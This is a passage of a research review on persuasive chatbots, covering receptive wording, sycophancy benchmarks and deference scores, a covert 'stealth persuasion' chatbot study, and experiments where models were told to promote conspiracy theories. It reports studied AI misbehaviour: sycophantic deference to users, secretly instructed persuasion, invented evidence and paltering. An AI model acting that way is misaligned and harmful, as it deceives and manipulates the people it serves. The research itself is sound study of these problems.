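Changing only the label isolates the effect of what people believe about their partner, but a real person also writes differently from a chatbot. Havin and Kleinman compared human and chatbot partners in Hebrew, with 200 participants and five yes-or-no questions, such as whether Israel should tax food high in saturated fat. Participants either talked to a partner on the messaging app Telegram or read paragraphs the partner had written. The partner was a person or a bot based on GPT-4, and the researchers told everyone which.

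After a conversation, people changed 19.2% of their answers if the partner was a bot and 23.6% if it was a person. After reading, the figures were 18.4% and 21.2%. None of the differences was significant. But each group had only 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and the researchers found only moderate evidence that bot and human conversations were equally effective.

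Some answers would have changed anyway, because people don't always answer a question the same way twice. No group answered the questions again without a partner, so it's unclear how many. But people changed their answers more often when they had initially disagreed with their partner, especially in conversation, so the partner probably had some influence.

We can learn little about receptiveness itself from the experiment, because the bot was instructed to be assertive and to acknowledge counterarguments, while the human partners received no advice on how to argue. Being labelled a machine may have put the bot at a disadvantage that its skill made up for, or the label may not have mattered. Either way, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people dismiss whatever a known machine tells them.

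### A receptive bot might invite more argument

Tomaino's findings raise an awkward possibility for anyone designing a receptive chatbot. If an AI persuades partly because people think it cannot be moved, a bot that says "You may be right, tell me more" could give up that advantage. People might argue back, come up with new reasons for their view and end up more attached to it. The theory that receptiveness lowers defensiveness predicts less counterarguing instead. Both effects could occur together:

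change in counterarguing = extra arguing because the bot seems persuadable − arguing avoided because people feel less defensive

The prediction is that receptive wording will help a chatbot less than it helps a person, and may even make the chatbot less persuasive, when people know it is a chatbot. Receptive wording could greatly change how persuadable a chatbot seems, but it has less effect for a person, who seems persuadable however they write.

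None of the experiments described here tests this prediction in full. Tomaino's comes closest to testing the link between perceived persuadability and arguing, but Tomaino told participants directly that the AI could be persuaded. People may not infer this from a hedge. They know that companies train chatbots to be polite, and may read "I see your point" as a stock phrase.

There is other evidence that beliefs about a chatbot affect how much people argue with it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Before the chat, some read a warning that the model was biased against their party. The strongest warning made agreement with the misconception fall by 28% less, 0.86 points instead of 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. People who read that warning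 also wrote more and argued more.

This fits the idea that arguing protects existing beliefs, but the warning also lowered trust, which could have reduced persuasion by itself. The experiment also varied whether the chatbot seemed partisan, not whether it seemed open to persuasion.

Experiments that varied a chatbot's manner offer some evidence against the prediction. People replied more receptively to Hruschka and Appel's receptive bots than to the unreceptive one, and those replies should contain less disagreement and negation rather than more. The listening bot also softened people's positions about as much as the unreceptive bot did. But people may have copied the receptive bots' wording while privately thinking of objections, and a small penalty for seeming persuadable could have cancelled out a small benefit from lower defensiveness.

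Zhu and colleagues' collaborative bot gave a stronger signal of openness, and people defending their own view still moved towards its position. But participants had been told to argue against the bot, and Tomaino found that giving people the goal of persuading their partner was enough to make them argue more with an AI. If participants were already arguing because of the task, the study cannot show much about whether a receptive opening would have started an argument.

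A direct test would randomise two things: whether participants think their partner is a person or an AI, and whether it writes receptively or bluntly. The arguments would stay the same. Researchers would ask how persuadable the partner seemed, count the participants' counterarguments and measure their positions before and after. The quantity of interest is:

(receptive AI − blunt AI) − (receptive person − blunt person)

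where each term is the average movement towards the partner's view. A negative result would support the prediction, provided that receptive wording also made the AI seem more persuadable and drew more counterarguments.

Researchers could also test two kinds of receptive bot. One would restate the user's view fairly and explain why it still disagrees, and the other would invite the user to change the bot's mind. Both would qualify as receptive, because conversational receptiveness requires only a willingness to engage. If the prediction is right, the firmer bot should persuade more. People might still prefer the bot that invites them to change its mind, and might reasonably think it a better partner for working out what is true.

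### Whether a machine can listen

Itzchakov, who led the Israeli listening experiments, thinks that something essential is missing when the listener is a machine. In *The Human Cost of a Listener That Never Gets It Wrong* (Psychology Today, 2026), Itzchakov writes that Carl Rogers, the psychologist most associated with active listening, regretted seeing it turned into a technique of nods and paraphrases. Rogers believed that listening takes the courage to let the speaker change you. Itzchakov argues that AI reproduces the behaviour without being willing to change, and validates people where a good human listener would sometimes challenge them. People who feel heard by another person become less certain of entrenched views, and Itzchakov doubts that a machine's validation can replace that.

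If listening requires being open to change, a chatbot that only produces suitable paraphrases does not listen, however good it makes people feel. But this definition doesn't determine what effects the paraphrases have. The research assistants who played good listeners in Itzchakov's own experiments presumably did not change their minds, yet the students they listened to became less extreme.

However, those students thought they had changed the listener's mind, and this belief may have mattered even though it was probably false. A chatbot that people regard as unpersuadable would have trouble creating the same impression. Itzchakov's objection is therefore more plausible as a claim about speakers, who may need to think that the listener could be persuaded, whether or not that is true.

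Some evidence suggests that labeling a message as AI-written makes people feel less heard. Boissin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak titled "AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact". GPT-3's wording also made people feel better understood in Argyle and colleagues' gun-control chats, but in those chats a person had chosen to send it.

A chatbot can produce some of the effects of a good listener even when people know it is a machine. Hruschka and Appel's listening bot raised intellectual humility, but it argued as well as asked questions, so the effect cannot be attributed to listening alone. The Socratic chatbot in *Beyond argumentation* is closer to a pure listener. It asked people to explain their own reasons, and it moderated extreme positions on one gun regulation.

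People may find it easier to confide in a machine about embarrassing subjects, but no more pleasant to be corrected by one. Ballot and colleagues cite research in mental health care and alcohol counselling in which people valued being able to discuss stigmatised topics with a chatbot without risking their reputation. Someone might tell a chatbot that they no longer share their friends' beliefs long before telling the friends. But Ballot and colleagues' own participants found an AI that disputed their beliefs slightly more threatening to their self-image than a supposed human who did the same (d = 0.24).

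To separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of believing the partner is human, researchers could repeat the Israeli experiments by text with a chatbot that asks questions and paraphrases but never argues. Half of the participants would think it was a person. If both groups' positions became equally moderate, feeling heard by a human would not be necessary for that effect. If only those who thought they were talking to a person became more moderate, Itzchakov would have a much stronger case. Researchers could also ask participants whether they thought they had changed their partner's mind, and compare the two groups' answers.

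## Telling receptiveness apart from sycophancy

A chatbot that says "I can see why you did that" may be about to disagree politely or to give in. Companies want to train their models not to give in, but a test that looks for kind words will penalise polite disagreement too. Recent experiments show that a model can be receptive without giving in, but also that asking a model to be more receptive makes it side with the user a little more often.

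### Four answers about a poem

In substantive sycophancy, a model changes its actual judgment to suit the user, for instance by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Social sycophancy is validation, praise or indirectness that may signal undue deference, whether or not the judgment changes. Isley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who says they like a poem and asks if the model likes it too. If the model would have thought the poem was poor without knowing the user's opinion, it could answer in four ways, paraphrased here.

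| | Keeps its own judgment | Changes its judgment to suit the user |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | I can see why you like it, but I think it has serious flaws. | I can see why you like it, and I think it's excellent too. |
| Dismissive | It's a bad poem, and you're wrong to like it. | I like it. |

Isley and colleagues call the top-left answer receptive independence, which means engaging constructively with the user's view while keeping independent judgment. Both answers in the top row begin with the same acknowledgement, so a test that checks only for acknowledgement cannot tell them apart.

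The left-hand column illustrates the distinction better than the right-hand column because it gives the same verdict in two very different manners. People are receptive to views they do not share, but in the right-hand column the model has adopted the user's opinion, so it has no disagreement to be receptive about. "I like it" is also more curt than dismissive.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 kinds of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94% of the experts thought sycophancy was a significant problem, they often disagreed about how to rate the behaviours. On average, they rated unwarranted praise 1.74 and deferential language 0.21. Ye and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Vennemeyer and others, who found that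 agreement and praise have separate representations inside a model and that researchers can strengthen or weaken each independently.

### What the ELEPHANT test counts

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a widely used test of social sycophancy, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Under the paper's theory, a model is sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge.

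The test has four parts. Validation means endorsing the user's feelings or perspective. Indirectness means offering vague suggestions instead of clear guidance. Framing means accepting the assumptions in the user's question. Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side the user is on.

For the first three, GPT-4o labels each reply as showing the behaviour or not, and the researchers compare the model with people who answered the same questions:

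score = share of model replies with the behaviour − share of human replies with it

On everyday advice questions, for example, models validated the user 72% of the time and people did so 22% of the time, which gives a score of 0.50. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models averaged 0.50 for validation, 0.57 for indirectness and 0.34 for framing.

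These scores depend heavily on the human baseline. The human replies to the Reddit posts were the forum's top-voted comments, which can be harsh. A model could score well above zero by flattering people, or just by being more polite than the commenters. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount of validation depends on the context, and they describe the human replies as a practical baseline, not an ideal.

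The moral part of the test, by contrast, measures the verdict. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. A model that clears the narrator both times has sided with whoever told the story. Models did this in 48% of cases on average, with rates from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. The models could answer only with a verdict, so a kind tone could not have affected this result.

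Researchers still use the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts it to compare chatbots' ordinary interfaces with the ones programmers use. If the test's first three parts really measure good manners, studies like this one will have the same problem.

### The same verdict in kinder words

Isley and colleagues tested this on the same Reddit posts. They gave each reply a social-sycophancy score from 0 to 4, with one point each for validation, indirectness, accepted framing and positivity. The positivity measure came from an older test of which of two replies is more positive. They scored the forum's top comments and four models' replies, keeping only those that told the poster they were in the wrong.

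Even among these critical replies, social sycophancy correlated at 0.64 with receptiveness, as measured by the researchers' language-model judge. The association appeared in the human comments and within each model's replies, so it did not arise just because some models are both more flattering and more receptive than others.

The correlation could still have another cause, since the most receptive replies may also have been the most lenient. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments using H.E.A.R., with instructions to keep the verdict and the reasons. Receptiveness rose by 1.50 standard deviations. A second model classified 97.9% of the rewrites as keeping the original verdict, yet the social-sycophancy scores rose sharply, with almost every rewrite counted as validating and as more positive.

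This result is close to guaranteed, because the rewriting instructions told the model to restate something the poster had said, and the judge for validation gives a point for acknowledging the poster's stated view. But the researchers are using this overlap to question the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Showing that two tests reward the same words is a good way to do that.

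The 97.9% figure comes from a lenient check, because the model that checked the verdicts was told to treat a soft "you're in the wrong" as equivalent to a plain one. A rewrite could therefore blame the poster less firmly and still pass, so some of the rise in sycophancy scores may reflect real softening. The prompt for the framing judge also included some instructions about validation by mistake, which may have made the framing and validation scores overlap more than they should. This probably had little effect, since the rise came mainly from validation and positivity.

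Isley and colleagues also found in a pilot that their judge sometimes counted sympathy for someone else in the story as validation of the poster. One comment told a man he was in the wrong and took his girlfriend's fears for her safety seriously, but the judge marked it as validating him. The labels published with ELEPHANT contained the same error. They changed the judge's instructions to specify whose feelings counted.

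### What readers preferred

A test that penalises receptive criticism does little harm if such criticism is no better than blunt criticism. To find out whether it is better, Isley and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 200 Americans. Each person read five of the Reddit posts, said whether the poster was in the wrong, and then compared an original reply with its receptive rewrite. Half of the original replies came from Reddit and half from models, and every original and rewrite said the poster was in the wrong.

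| Gain from rewriting | Human replies | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, in points on a seven-point scale | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Quality, among readers who blamed the poster | 1.66 | 0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.28) |
| Which reply the poster would be likelier to listen to (−2 to +2) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Whose advice the reader would rather seek (−2 to +2) | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Readers greatly preferred the receptive versions of human comments. Readers who blamed the poster also preferred them, which suggests that readers were not just favouring the reply that was easier on someone they sympathised with. For model replies, the gain in quality was small, and not statistically significant among readers who blamed the poster. Those readers still thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive version.

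The difference between human and model replies is striking, because rewriting raised receptiveness by similar amounts, 2.70 standard deviations for human replies and 2.20 for model replies. The researchers point out that the models' replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive before any rewriting. Across all the posts, readers' sense that the rewrite would get a better hearing fell by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of receptiveness in the original. The models' head start would therefore account for about

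1.4 × 0.35 = 0.49 points

of the 0.76-point gap between 1.00 and 0.24. The rest may come from other things that rewriting changed. GPT-5.6 Terra turned forum comments into polished prose and had permission to drop sarcasm and put-downs, so readers may have been rewarding fluency and the absence of insults as well as receptiveness. The researchers acknowledge the point about fluency. For a company with a reasonably civil chatbot, 0.13 is a better guide than 1.50 to what more receptiveness would add.

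The experiment measured stated preferences and did not test whether anyone changed their mind. No participant was being told that they had behaved badly, and readers could only guess what the poster would listen to.

### Measuring deference

To find out whether a model gives in, Isley and colleagues compared each model with itself. The model first answers the post as the user wrote it. It then answers a neutral version of the same events, told about "Person A". Another model compares the two replies and decides whether they assign the user the same amount of fault, ignoring differences in tone. Each post receives a value R:

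- R = 1 if the neutral telling assigns the user more fault than the user's own telling
- R = 0 if the neutral telling assigns the user less fault
- R = 0.5 if both assign the same fault

The deference score is the average of R over all the posts. Suppose a model answers ten posts. In seven, its two verdicts match. In two, it blames the user more when it hears the neutral version, and in one it blames the user less. Its score is

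(2 × 1 + 7 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.55

A score above 0.5 means the model tends to go easier on the user. The distance from 0.5 is half the difference between the share of posts where the model is easier on the user and the share where it is harder, which here is (0.2 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.05.

This measure does not need a correct answer to each moral question, which is an advantage because readers in the experiment often disagreed with Reddit's verdict. Even when the top Reddit comment and a model both blamed the poster, 27% of the time readers said the poster was not in the wrong. When a model clears someone Reddit condemned, its answer may reflect a different moral judgment rather than sycophancy.

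Before any changes, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so none of them favoured the user on balance. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56. GPT-5.6 Terra was much more receptive than the Claude and Gemini models but no more deferential, so receptiveness and deference can vary separately in models people use.

The score cannot distinguish a consistent model from one that goes easier on the user in half the posts and harder in the other half, since both would score 0.5. Claude does not seem to have been this inconsistent. Its score had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.50 on 200 posts, which is too narrow for a model whose verdicts often flipped. If the researchers calculated the interval in the usual way, the two verdicts differed on roughly one post in eight. However, the model comparing the verdicts was told to choose "same" when unsure,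 which would pull scores towards 0.5 and make small amounts of deference harder to detect.

### Settling the verdict first

The researchers then tried to make Claude and Gemini more receptive in two ways. The first was to describe H.E.A.R. to the model and ask it to answer in that style. This raised receptiveness, but it also raised deference, from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini. Claude went from being harder on the user on balance, by 6% of posts, to being easier on the user, by 12%.

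This happened even though the instructions said the H.E.A.R. techniques were not for conceding or splitting the difference. Telling a model to change only its manner was not enough to stop its judgment from changing too.

In the second method, the model wrote its ordinary answer, then rewrote it receptively, with instructions to keep the draft's verdict and reasons. Claude's deference score was 0.48 and Gemini's was 0.50, almost the same as before. Their receptiveness still rose, by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini.

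A likely explanation is that language models write one word at a time, and what they have already written affects what comes next. A reply that opens with a sympathetic account of the user's reasons may drift towards a sympathetic verdict. If a draft already contains the verdict, sympathy added later can't change it. Isley and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their method works, as we would expect if it were true.

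If a model's first draft gives in to the user, the rewritten version will still give in, only more gracefully. The researchers did not try the method on Llama, the only model that was deferential to begin with. Their score also measures only how a model is affected by hearing one party's side of a moral conflict, so a model might score well and still abandon a correct answer when a user insists that it is wrong.

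### The harm that agreement does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans.

In the first two studies, participants imagined being someone in a conflict whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. In all three, people who got the sycophantic advice felt more strongly that they were in the right, and were less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship.

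| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" (points out of 7) | Willingness to repair (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed human or AI adviser | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for one conversation, even in the live chats. But every comparison was with critical advice, and no group went without advice, so some of the gap could come from honest advice helping people rather than flattering advice harming them. Either way, people who really were in the wrong would have been better off with the honest advice.

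The first experiment also closely resembles the two-by-two example of the poem, because it varied both the verdict and whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Being told that they had done nothing wrong affected how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, but the style made no significant difference to either. This supports Isley and colleagues' view that a test should assess the verdict. However, the warm style consisted of emotion, informality and personal connection, all of which a reply can have without engaging with anyone's reasons.

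One reason for the harm may be that flattering advice leaves the other person out. In the paper's 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other party or consider their perspective. Receptiveness to the user doesn't prevent this, because a chatbot can restate a user's grievance against a sister or flatmate well and never ask what that person might say.

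Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and wanted to use the chatbot again. This makes the preference experiment by Isley and colleagues harder to interpret, since people evidently like being flattered as well as being engaged with. Isley and colleagues partly addressed this problem by keeping the verdict constant and asking people who had no stake in the conflict. But a preference for a receptive chatbot would not by itself show that it gives good advice.

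Manner and content also seem to affect political attitudes differently. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rathje and others that separated a sycophantic chatbot's validating language from its one-sided facts. The validating language mainly made people enjoy the conversation and think well of the chatbot, while the one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. This fits the large persuasion studies, in which information changed attitudes more than rapport did. A model could therefore pass a test for flattery and still make people's views more extreme by politely supplying only the facts that support them.

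Warmth is riskier when developers train it into a model. In an early version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that models they trained to be warmer gave more wrong answers to factual questions, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a false belief. Cheng and colleagues detected no harm to participants from a warm style when the verdict stayed the same, but trying to produce that style can change what the model says, as asking for receptiveness did with Claude and Gemini.

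### When the chatbot is the one that moves

A single reply gives a model only one chance to give in. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues tracked both the person and the chatbot through longer arguments. They assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a statement against their opinion and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating a chatbot that began by opposing them. In one version, the chatbot was given their background and general opinions.

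People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's stance moved much more, towards the view of the person it was supposed to argue against. Both moved more when the chatbot was given personal information, and each was most likely to shift after the participant told a personal story.

In Tomaino's experiments, people thought an AI was harder to persuade than a human, but here the AI was easier to persuade. The result also gives some reason to doubt that openness invites openness in return, since the chatbot's concessions did not bring the participants any closer to its position.

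The drift may not be sycophancy. A reasonable debater changes position when the other side makes a good point, and Ye and colleagues cite a definition under which a model is sycophantic only if it shifts further than the evidence justifies. The researchers had also told the chatbot which side to take, so when it moved towards the participant, it may sometimes have been returning to the view it would have expressed without that instruction. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same arguments from a neutral source and checking whether it shifts as far.

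Other evidence suggests that pressure during a conversation does matter. Ye and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's data on real use, sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Pushback may not be the whole cause, since users may push back more on the topics where models are weakest. Even so, a deference score from a single reply probably understates how often a model gives in over a long argument. Drafting a verdict first might help less in such arguments, because the model would have to stick to that verdict over many turns.

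### Whether to keep the tests

In the ELEPHANT paper, Cheng and colleagues give several reasons to measure social sycophancy even though it depends on context. Someone who asks for advice cannot look up the right answer and may mistake a flattering reply for a neutral one. The problem is often visible only across thousands of replies. Tests of factual sycophancy cannot replace this measurement because they can rank the same models in the opposite order. Gemini was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in a test of whether models abandon correct answers.

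Training may also make models more flattering if nobody checks for it. Cheng and colleagues examined data on which replies people prefer, the kind companies use to train chatbots, and found that the preferred replies were more validating and more indirect than the rejected ones.

The best argument for the tests is that many bad answers contain no verdict. Suppose a user asks how to make their sister apologise. A chatbot that helps draft the message has accepted that the sister is at fault without saying so. There is no stated judgment to compare with its response to a neutral account of the dispute, but ELEPHANT's framing score would count the accepted assumption. Ye and colleagues found that researchers have neglected such implicit forms of sycophancy. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 covered models that openly contradict a correct answer to suit the user, and only 16 covered models that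 favour the user's opinion through framing, hedging or omission.

Isley and colleagues would keep the tests. They accept that tact can hide an important conclusion or reinforce a false belief, but they ask test designers to show that the behaviours being penalised cause harm in the setting where they are measured. Their criticism applies most to validation and positivity. It does not cover the moral part of ELEPHANT, which they did not use. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) extended that part to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, and found less moral sycophancy.

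The ELEPHANT paper contains evidence that reducing sycophancy can also reduce receptiveness in practice. When the researchers told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models removed all such language, even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" did not fix this, because the models then applied the instruction to nearly every question or to almost none. A company that trained for the lowest possible sycophancy score could end up with a model like the dismissive critic of the poem.

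Reporting validation and deference scores together would be safer. High validation is probably good manners when the deference score is near 0.5, but deserves investigation when it is 0.6. Legislators may need a similar distinction. A California bill, SB 1119, would define a chatbot as "excessively sycophantic" by its likely effect on a user's autonomy and decisions, without listing the behaviours that have this effect.

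An experiment combining the two designs could settle much of the argument. People would discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that had already classed them as in the wrong, and it would tell half of them bluntly and half receptively. The researchers would then ask people what they thought the verdict was, and check a few weeks later whether they had apologised. If the receptive version led to more apologies, penalising its wording would be a mistake. If it left people thinking the chatbot had cleared them, the social-sycophancy score would have detected a real harm that the deference score missed.

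## Everyday use and deliberate misuse of persuasive chatbots

In most of the chatbot experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic. Outside these experiments, people ask chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and they can leave whenever they like. A chatbot that persuades people in a survey may therefore change few minds in everyday life. But someone who wants to mislead people can use the same persuasive abilities without disclosing that a chatbot is involved.

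### A chatbot with an undisclosed opinion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it as an everyday assistant. After four weeks, once people were used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used an ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

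The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally when people talk about jobs, money or automation. The stealth chatbot could raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
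|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero. It was statistically significant only on the preregistered one-tailed test, and the one-point shift in votes was not significant. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing over time.

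The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions straight after it, whereas many in the stealth group had last seen an argument about basic income days or weeks earlier. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small, so they don't know how much of the 0.36 lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect of one conversation disappeared within months.

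### Attention and choice

In most conversations, the stealth chatbot had no opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw a mention of basic income, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

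Rarity is only part of the explanation. The secret instruction increased the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they did not shift any further. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one. A passing remark leaves little room for the facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive.

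In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers chose the topic. They paid participants to discuss social media, and secretly told the chatbot to present it favourably to some and evenly to the rest. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore shift opinions if people spend a whole conversation on the subject, which they seldom do by choice.

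Users with the stealth chatbot were also more likely than the control group to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations), and both groups sent about the same number of messages. Still, a company whose chatbot raised politics more often or argued harder would presumably annoy more of its customers.

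Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their results could overstate or understate how persuasive chatbots are in everyday use. Their topic was an easy one, and people might have had fewer conversations without payment. But the instruction was restrained, nobody had trained the models for persuasion, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so a determined company could do more to persuade people.

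The experiment did not deliberately vary the chatbot's manner, so it cannot show whether a receptive style would have helped. The chatbot usually argued for basic income directly, but when it argued against the policy, it often acknowledged the benefits first. Its arguments for the policy moved opponents by 0.057 standard deviations, and its arguments against moved supporters by 0.022. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of acknowledgement, because the chatbot also argued against the policy less often and the two groups held different views to begin with.

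Receptiveness might affect how often people talk about politics more than it affects the outcome of each conversation. Hruschka and Appel's participants were far more willing to talk again to the listening bot than to the unreceptive one. If people returned to political subjects more often with a receptive assistant, it could influence them more overall without being more persuasive in a single conversation. Nobody has tested this over weeks of ordinary use.

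### An advantage that shrank with practice

Repeated contact may also teach people to be wary. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. A partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn it for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be human or AI.

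When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Claude's advantage was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. A second model, DeepSeek v3, started about 7 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost 0.8 points per question, so it had no advantage by the end. The human persuaders did not become less effective.

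The decline was clear only when the models argued for wrong answers. It was also sharp after people had noticed that a model was wrong, which the researchers inferred when someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the model argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before noticing an error and 60.5% afterwards. Noticing that a human was wrong made almost no difference. These results partly support Stafford's expectation that people will stop trusting inaccurate models, at least where they can recognise the mistakes.

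The analysis was exploratory, and answering ten quiz questions in one sitting is not much like using an assistant for months. Quiz questions also have right answers, which some people already know. Claude was still better than people at misleading quiz takers. Its wrong advice left their accuracy 15.1 points below that of people who took the quiz alone, compared with 7.8 points for wrong advice from human persuaders.

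### The same skill turned to conspiracy theories

People are much less likely to notice when a chatbot is misleading them if they don't know the subject. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and only those who started between 25 and 75 took part. A fact-checking model classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

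| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Both versions of GPT-4o that were allowed to invent evidence were about as persuasive when promoting a theory as when refuting it. The standard model's safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. However, refutation produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot refuted the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory.

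The new refutation experiments provide evidence that refutation works, separate from the well-known 2024 study in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Science* has flagged that paper because of a mismatch between the manuscript and the published analysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers reported the problem themselves, and their reanalysis gives results of similar size.

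People liked the misleading chatbot, which promoted a theory, better than the one that refuted it. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading chatbot more collaborative (0.83 compared with 0.41 on a scale from −2 to +2), thought its arguments were stronger, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the misleading chatbot and by 0.37 after talking to the refuting one. They thought the two were about equally unbiased. A pooled analysis later in the paper reports higher ratings for the refuting chatbot, but this is probably a slip, because it contradicts the abstract and the first two experiments.

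Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds but left refutation about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not try, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did comply, it was still less persuasive than without the instruction. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without this instruction. It argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote one, and belief fell by 14 points.

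Accuracy did not remove the problem, because true statements can mislead. A chatbot can stress a suspicious detail and omit the ordinary explanation. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. It is hard to police because a fact-checker who examines each sentence separately will find nothing wrong.

Correction worked well when, after a chatbot had promoted a theory, a model told people in a second conversation which claims were false and why. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the study. But the correction came immediately, and the model had the whole transcript, including the claims it needed to rebut. Few people misled by a chatbot in private would get such a correction.

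### Why a receptive manner is no evidence of honesty

Costello and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's manner, so the higher ratings for the misleading chatbot do not show that a receptive manner made its claims more convincing. The researchers suggest that people found it more collaborative because it affirmed a theory they already half believed. The ratings do show that how cooperative a chatbot feels is a poor guide to whether it is being deceptive.

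Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the reason clear:

odds of honesty after = odds of honesty before × P(receptive if honest) / P(receptive if dishonest)

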